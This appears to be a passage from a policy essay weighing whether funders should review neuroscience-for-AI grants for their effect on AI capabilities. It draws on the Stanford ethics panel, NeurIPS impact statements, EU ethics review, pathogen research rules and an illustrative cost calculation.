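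The panel raised issues that applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 small projects, but these were mostly familiar ones, such as harm to minority groups or misuse by repressive governments. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns into 14 themes, none of which is a general gain in AI capability. The nearest are dual use and harms to society such as job losses. Stanford's experience is good evidence that academics will accept a review that controls their funding, but it doesn't show that a panel can recognise research that will make AI more capable.

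A capability panel would often hear the argument made in one Stanford case. A team building AI to analyse satellite-style images admitted that authoritarian states could use it for surveillance, but argued that the project added little risk because those states could already build their own. The panel replied that this was an assumption and suggested collecting data on existing surveillance, but it passed the project without requiring an answer. Neuroscientists could likewise say that someone else would soon find the same learning rule. They might be right, but a panel would have little evidence either way.

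Stanford's remedy for vague answers may also work badly for NeuroAI grants. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then play it down, so the organisers began requiring a plan to reduce the risk. A team can protect privacy by collecting less data, but the mouse team could not have changed its experiment to produce an equation that explained memory but was useless to AI companies.

The workload seems manageable. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that if staff screened proposals first, only about half would need to go to professors. The Stanford Daily reported that the panel later took requests from researchers outside the grant process and began expanding beyond the AI institute.

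### What people write when asked about harm

The largest test of a disclosure question was in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a broader impact statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively declined to answer. In a separate survey cited there, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

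Authors opted out of the broader impact statement in a quarter of the theory papers, compared with 2% of the applied ones. NeurIPS had told them they could do so if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a particular application. That exemption is reasonable for a question about misuse, but it would defeat the purpose of a question about capabilities, because a general learning method could improve many AI systems at once.

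Confusion about the purpose of broader impact statements made them worse. According to one official page, a statement could not by itself cause a rejection, but another page included a warning that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors listed only benefits, and others wrote that the consequences depended too much on the application to discuss.

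Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with the GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. So a team that knows it has made AI more capable can give a useful answer, at least once it has the result.

Grant applicants have an extra reason to stay positive about their work, because they want the money. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders word their impact criteria around public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. *That's important, but* (2023) suggests that funders should ask for an analysis of unintended consequences alongside the proposal. This analysis would probably work better if it did not affect the proposal's score.

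Ethics experts find more issues in grant proposals than applicants declare, at least for familiar risks. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals selected for EU funding. The experts very rarely rejected a project, and they attached no conditions to 42% of the proposals. In the other 58%, they found about 18,300 issues, while the applicants had declared about 8,000. This comparison leaves out the proposals that the experts cleared, so it overstates the gap for applicants in general. The experts also had established rules on matters such as personal data and research abroad, and no such rules exist for AI capability.

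The timing of a review also matters. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that the AI conference ICLR had rejected, or that authors had withdrawn, after a reviewer raised an ethics concern. In 83% of the later versions, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures in question. In 153 cases, they had mainly changed the wording. By the time a team submits a paper to a conference, it has usually collected its data and finished most of its experiments. The 83% figure may understate the effect of the reviews because it excludes projects that authors abandoned.

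Nishi and colleagues conclude that ethics review should start earlier. For basic neuroscience, however, an early reviewer has almost nothing to assess. A yearly review is a compromise between reviewing before the effects can be known and reviewing when it is too late to change anything. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make the related argument that, in research ethics generally, approval before a study starts can become a box-ticking exercise, and that reviewers should also look back at what happened.

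### Lessons from dual-use review in biology

Biologists have much more experience reviewing research for dangerous knowledge. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out key details from papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice three months later after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. The dispute made them some of the best-known virology papers of the decade. The researchers had finished the experiments and discussed them with colleagues before the board intervened, so it could only advise on how much to publish.

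The United States has since moved towards stopping such work before it starts. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 over possible gain-of-function research are still on hold under the policy of July 2026. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the new policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also describes supporters of tighter rules who fear the policy's vague wording will complicate matters.

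Deciding which research needs review would be a bigger problem for AI than for biology. A biologist can at least name a microbe and a dangerous property, such as spreading more easily. The equivalent for neuroscience might be "a finding that could help machines learn more efficiently", which describes much of the research on memory. A funder could use a narrower definition, such as a method that has already improved an AI system on a standard test, but this would miss the mouse equation until someone turned it into a program.

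### An illustrative break-even case

Suppose a review costs $2,000 per grant, or 20 hours of expert time at $100 an hour. Suppose also that one grant in 1,000 leads to a real capability gain, and that the review improves the outcome in one in ten of those cases. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

Reviewing 10,000 grants would cost $20 million. Ten of them would lead to a real gain, and the review would change one. It is therefore worth the money only if the harm avoided in that one case is more than $20 million. In general,

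harm avoided per changed case > c / (p × q)

Here c is the cost of a review, p is the share of reviewed grants that yield a real gain, and q is the share of those cases that the review usefully changes.

| Change to the assumptions | Harm avoided must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| The review also delays other useful research, at an average cost of $1,000 per grant | $30 million |
| Only one grant in 10,000 yields a real gain | $200 million |
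| Only one grant in 10,000 yields a real gain, and the review changes one such case in 100 | $2 billion |
| Stated criteria select 5% of grants, which include 80% of the real gains | $1.25 million |

The last row shows why a funder might prefer to review only some projects, but it assumes criteria for choosing them that work far better than anyone has demonstrated.

A threshold of $20 million is low if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because cutting the risk of a $20 trillion disaster by one in a million would reach it. But the harm avoided has to be net of lost benefits, since most capability gains have benefits that a delay would also postpone. If another laboratory would have published the same method six months later, the review prevents only the harm those six months would have caused. The answer depends heavily on p and q, and nobody has good estimates of either.

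### The case for review

A funder can influence research before publication more than anyone can afterward, when developers can read it. Public funders also pay for many of the most expensive brain recordings and maps, so their choices affect which findings become available.

Openly NeuroAI projects would require little extra effort. Applicants under NIH's NeuroAI topic already have to think about computing to describe the benefits, so they could consider the risks at the same time.

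At the NSF workshop of August 2025, students and postdocs drew up their own list of the field's weaknesses, which Fellous and colleagues reproduce. Under ethics and safety, it includes "Evaluating ethics/safety contributions in grant evaluations or hiring decisions", as well as foresight about the risks of new technology and common ethical principles. The quoted item, which was not a formal petition, asks that researchers get credit for contributions to safety rather than that reviewers block risky work. A funder could do this by giving extra points to proposals that include safety research, without estimating anyone's effect on AI capabilities.

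Ankit Patel argued for closer scrutiny on different grounds at the National Academies workshop in 2024. He proposed a higher bar for neuroscience experiments that aim to advance AI, urged reviewers to be sceptical of such claims, and thought neuroscientists should put more effort into medical problems such as treatment-resistant depression. He worried that the experiments would fail to help AI, whereas supporters of capability review worry that they might succeed. Either kind of scrutiny would make it harder to get a grant by promising better AI. Applicants might then leave the promise out, which would deprive reviewers of the clearest warning sign in the application.

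A review could also help a funder choose what to support. If a panel agreed with Steven Byrnes that research on social drives is safer than research on how the cortex learns, it could recommend funding more research on social drives without rejecting any proposals.

### Objections and replies

Reviewers may be unable to predict which findings will matter to AI. No panel in 1959 could have foreseen that recordings from the cat's visual cortex would lead to the neocognitron. Supporters of review can reply that a yearly review doesn't need such foresight, because it looks at results as they arrive. This reply works well for a learning rule that a company could use within a year or two, but poorly for findings that engineers can't use until long after the grant has ended, such as the cat recordings, which are the best-documented case of neuroscience contributing to AI.

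Medical research could suffer, as it did when the tuberculosis projects were paused. A funder could exempt work on particular diseases and devices unless the team produced a general method for training networks. Staff could clear most other projects without a panel. The exemption would be hardest to apply to projects that combine medicine and computing, as NIH's NeuroAI topic requires. Delaying one of these by mistake could harm patients, while the benefit to AI safety would be speculative.

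Review might lead researchers to take their work abroad or into companies. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the Stanford review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can seek money elsewhere, but that also limits what a refusal can achieve. A refusal could even backfire, since a company may keep secret what a university would have published, leaving both the funder and outsiders unable to track it. Even the new US policy on pathogens does not yet cover privately funded research, and the government wants a new law to do so. Advice and extra money for safety give researchers no reason to leave, but delays and refusals do, so these would need either agreement among several funders or a project that few other funders could afford.

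A review could also draw attention to the ideas that worry reviewers, since any AI company could use a public list of grants that experts expect to improve AI. The panel could keep its assessments confidential and publish only summary information, such as the number of projects it examined and the kinds of advice it gave, but then outsiders could not check whether its judgements were good. The panel might release the assessments after ten years, when companies would have little to gain from them and researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

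Jonathan Cohen warned at the National Academies workshop that policies should be sensible enough not to inhibit the development of AI, and his warning applies to grant review too. He also accepted that research needs to be ethical and safe, so his warning is mainly about heavy or badly designed rules. His standard would probably allow a single question or a yearly look at the portfolio but rule out a broad power to refuse grants. Still, even light rules can inhibit research in ways that no statistic would record. For example, a young scientist who hears that research on learning attracts extra questions may choose another topic.

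Singling out neuroscience may be hard to justify. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the same workshop that regulators should treat AI models alike, whether they come from neuroscience or computer science. If that principle applies to grants, a funder that reviews brain research should also review ordinary machine learning, which has contributed far more to recent capability gains. NSF funds both and could review both, but at much greater cost. A funder that supports only neuroscience could reply that it is responsible for its own grants, whatever other funders do.

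People who accept a review disagree about how much power the panel should have. Most of the Stanford interviewees thought it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though several wanted applicants to have a chance to revise it first. One engineer argued that a panel should stop research only when it can show that people are being harmed, not because of what a technology might become. Capability-impact reviews would almost always concern what might happen, so a panel held to that standard could give advice but could rarely reject a proposal.

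### Facts that would favour each option

Not reviewing NeuroAI grants for their effect on AI capabilities would be the best choice if neuroscience continues to contribute little to AI that engineers would not soon find anyway. The case against review would be stronger still if expert panels, shown old grant files without the later history, could not identify the projects that turned out to matter.

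Asking applicants how their work might affect AI capabilities would be worthwhile if they can foresee such effects and will admit them. A funder could test this by adding the question to one programme's applications, withholding the answers from reviewers, and comparing them with the research's actual effects five years later. If nearly all applicants report no apparent effect, including teams whose methods AI developers later use, the question is not worth asking.

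Yearly portfolio review is most useful if important results usually appear in progress reports before companies adopt them. It would also make sense if the effect on AI capabilities comes from many small findings combined, since no reviewer of a single project would notice it. Past progress reports could show how often either has happened.

Triggered project review is the most expensive option per project, so it would be easiest to justify if a few recognisable projects account for most of the risk. The funder would also need evidence that review panels change what teams do, rather than just how they describe it, and that a refused team could not quickly find money elsewhere. A single finding that could greatly speed up dangerous AI would strengthen the case for powers to delay or refuse grants, even if most of the panels' warnings turned out to be wrong.
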